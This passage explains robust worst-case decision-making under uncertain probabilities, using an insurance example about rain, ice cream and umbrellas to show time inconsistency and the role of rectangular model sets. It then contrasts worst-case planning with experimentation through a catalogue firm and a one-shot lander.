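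Before the assignment, the best plan is not to insure. With an 80% chance of rain, the expected loss is 8 for ice cream and 2 for umbrellas, which averages 5. With a 20% chance, the losses are reversed and the average is still 5. But once assigned to either product, the trader faces a worst-case expected loss of 8 and buys insurance for 6. The worst-case planner, like the player who minimised variance, therefore rejects the original plan.

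The set of models isn't rectangular, because the same chance of rain applies to both assignments. Making it rectangular means allowing both an 80% chance of rain for ice cream and a 20% chance for umbrellas. The uninsured plan then has a worst case of 8 from the start, and insuring is the best choice both before and after the assignment. The recursion is valid again, but only because the enlarged set includes a combination nobody believes in. Keeping the original set avoids the excess caution this causes, but finding the best policy is then computationally hard in general.

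Rectangularity also removes most of the value of learning. If the probabilities can change independently at every stage, observing yesterday's weather doesn't help estimate today's chance of rain.

The two approaches can therefore lead to opposite actions. Because the catalogue firm knew little about how its best customers would behave without catalogues, a worst-case planner would keep mailing them all, while a planner who values information would stop mailing a few to find out. Experimenting makes more sense for the firm, which can limit the test to a small group and use the result for years. Worst-case planning is better suited to a lander that has only one chance to touch down.
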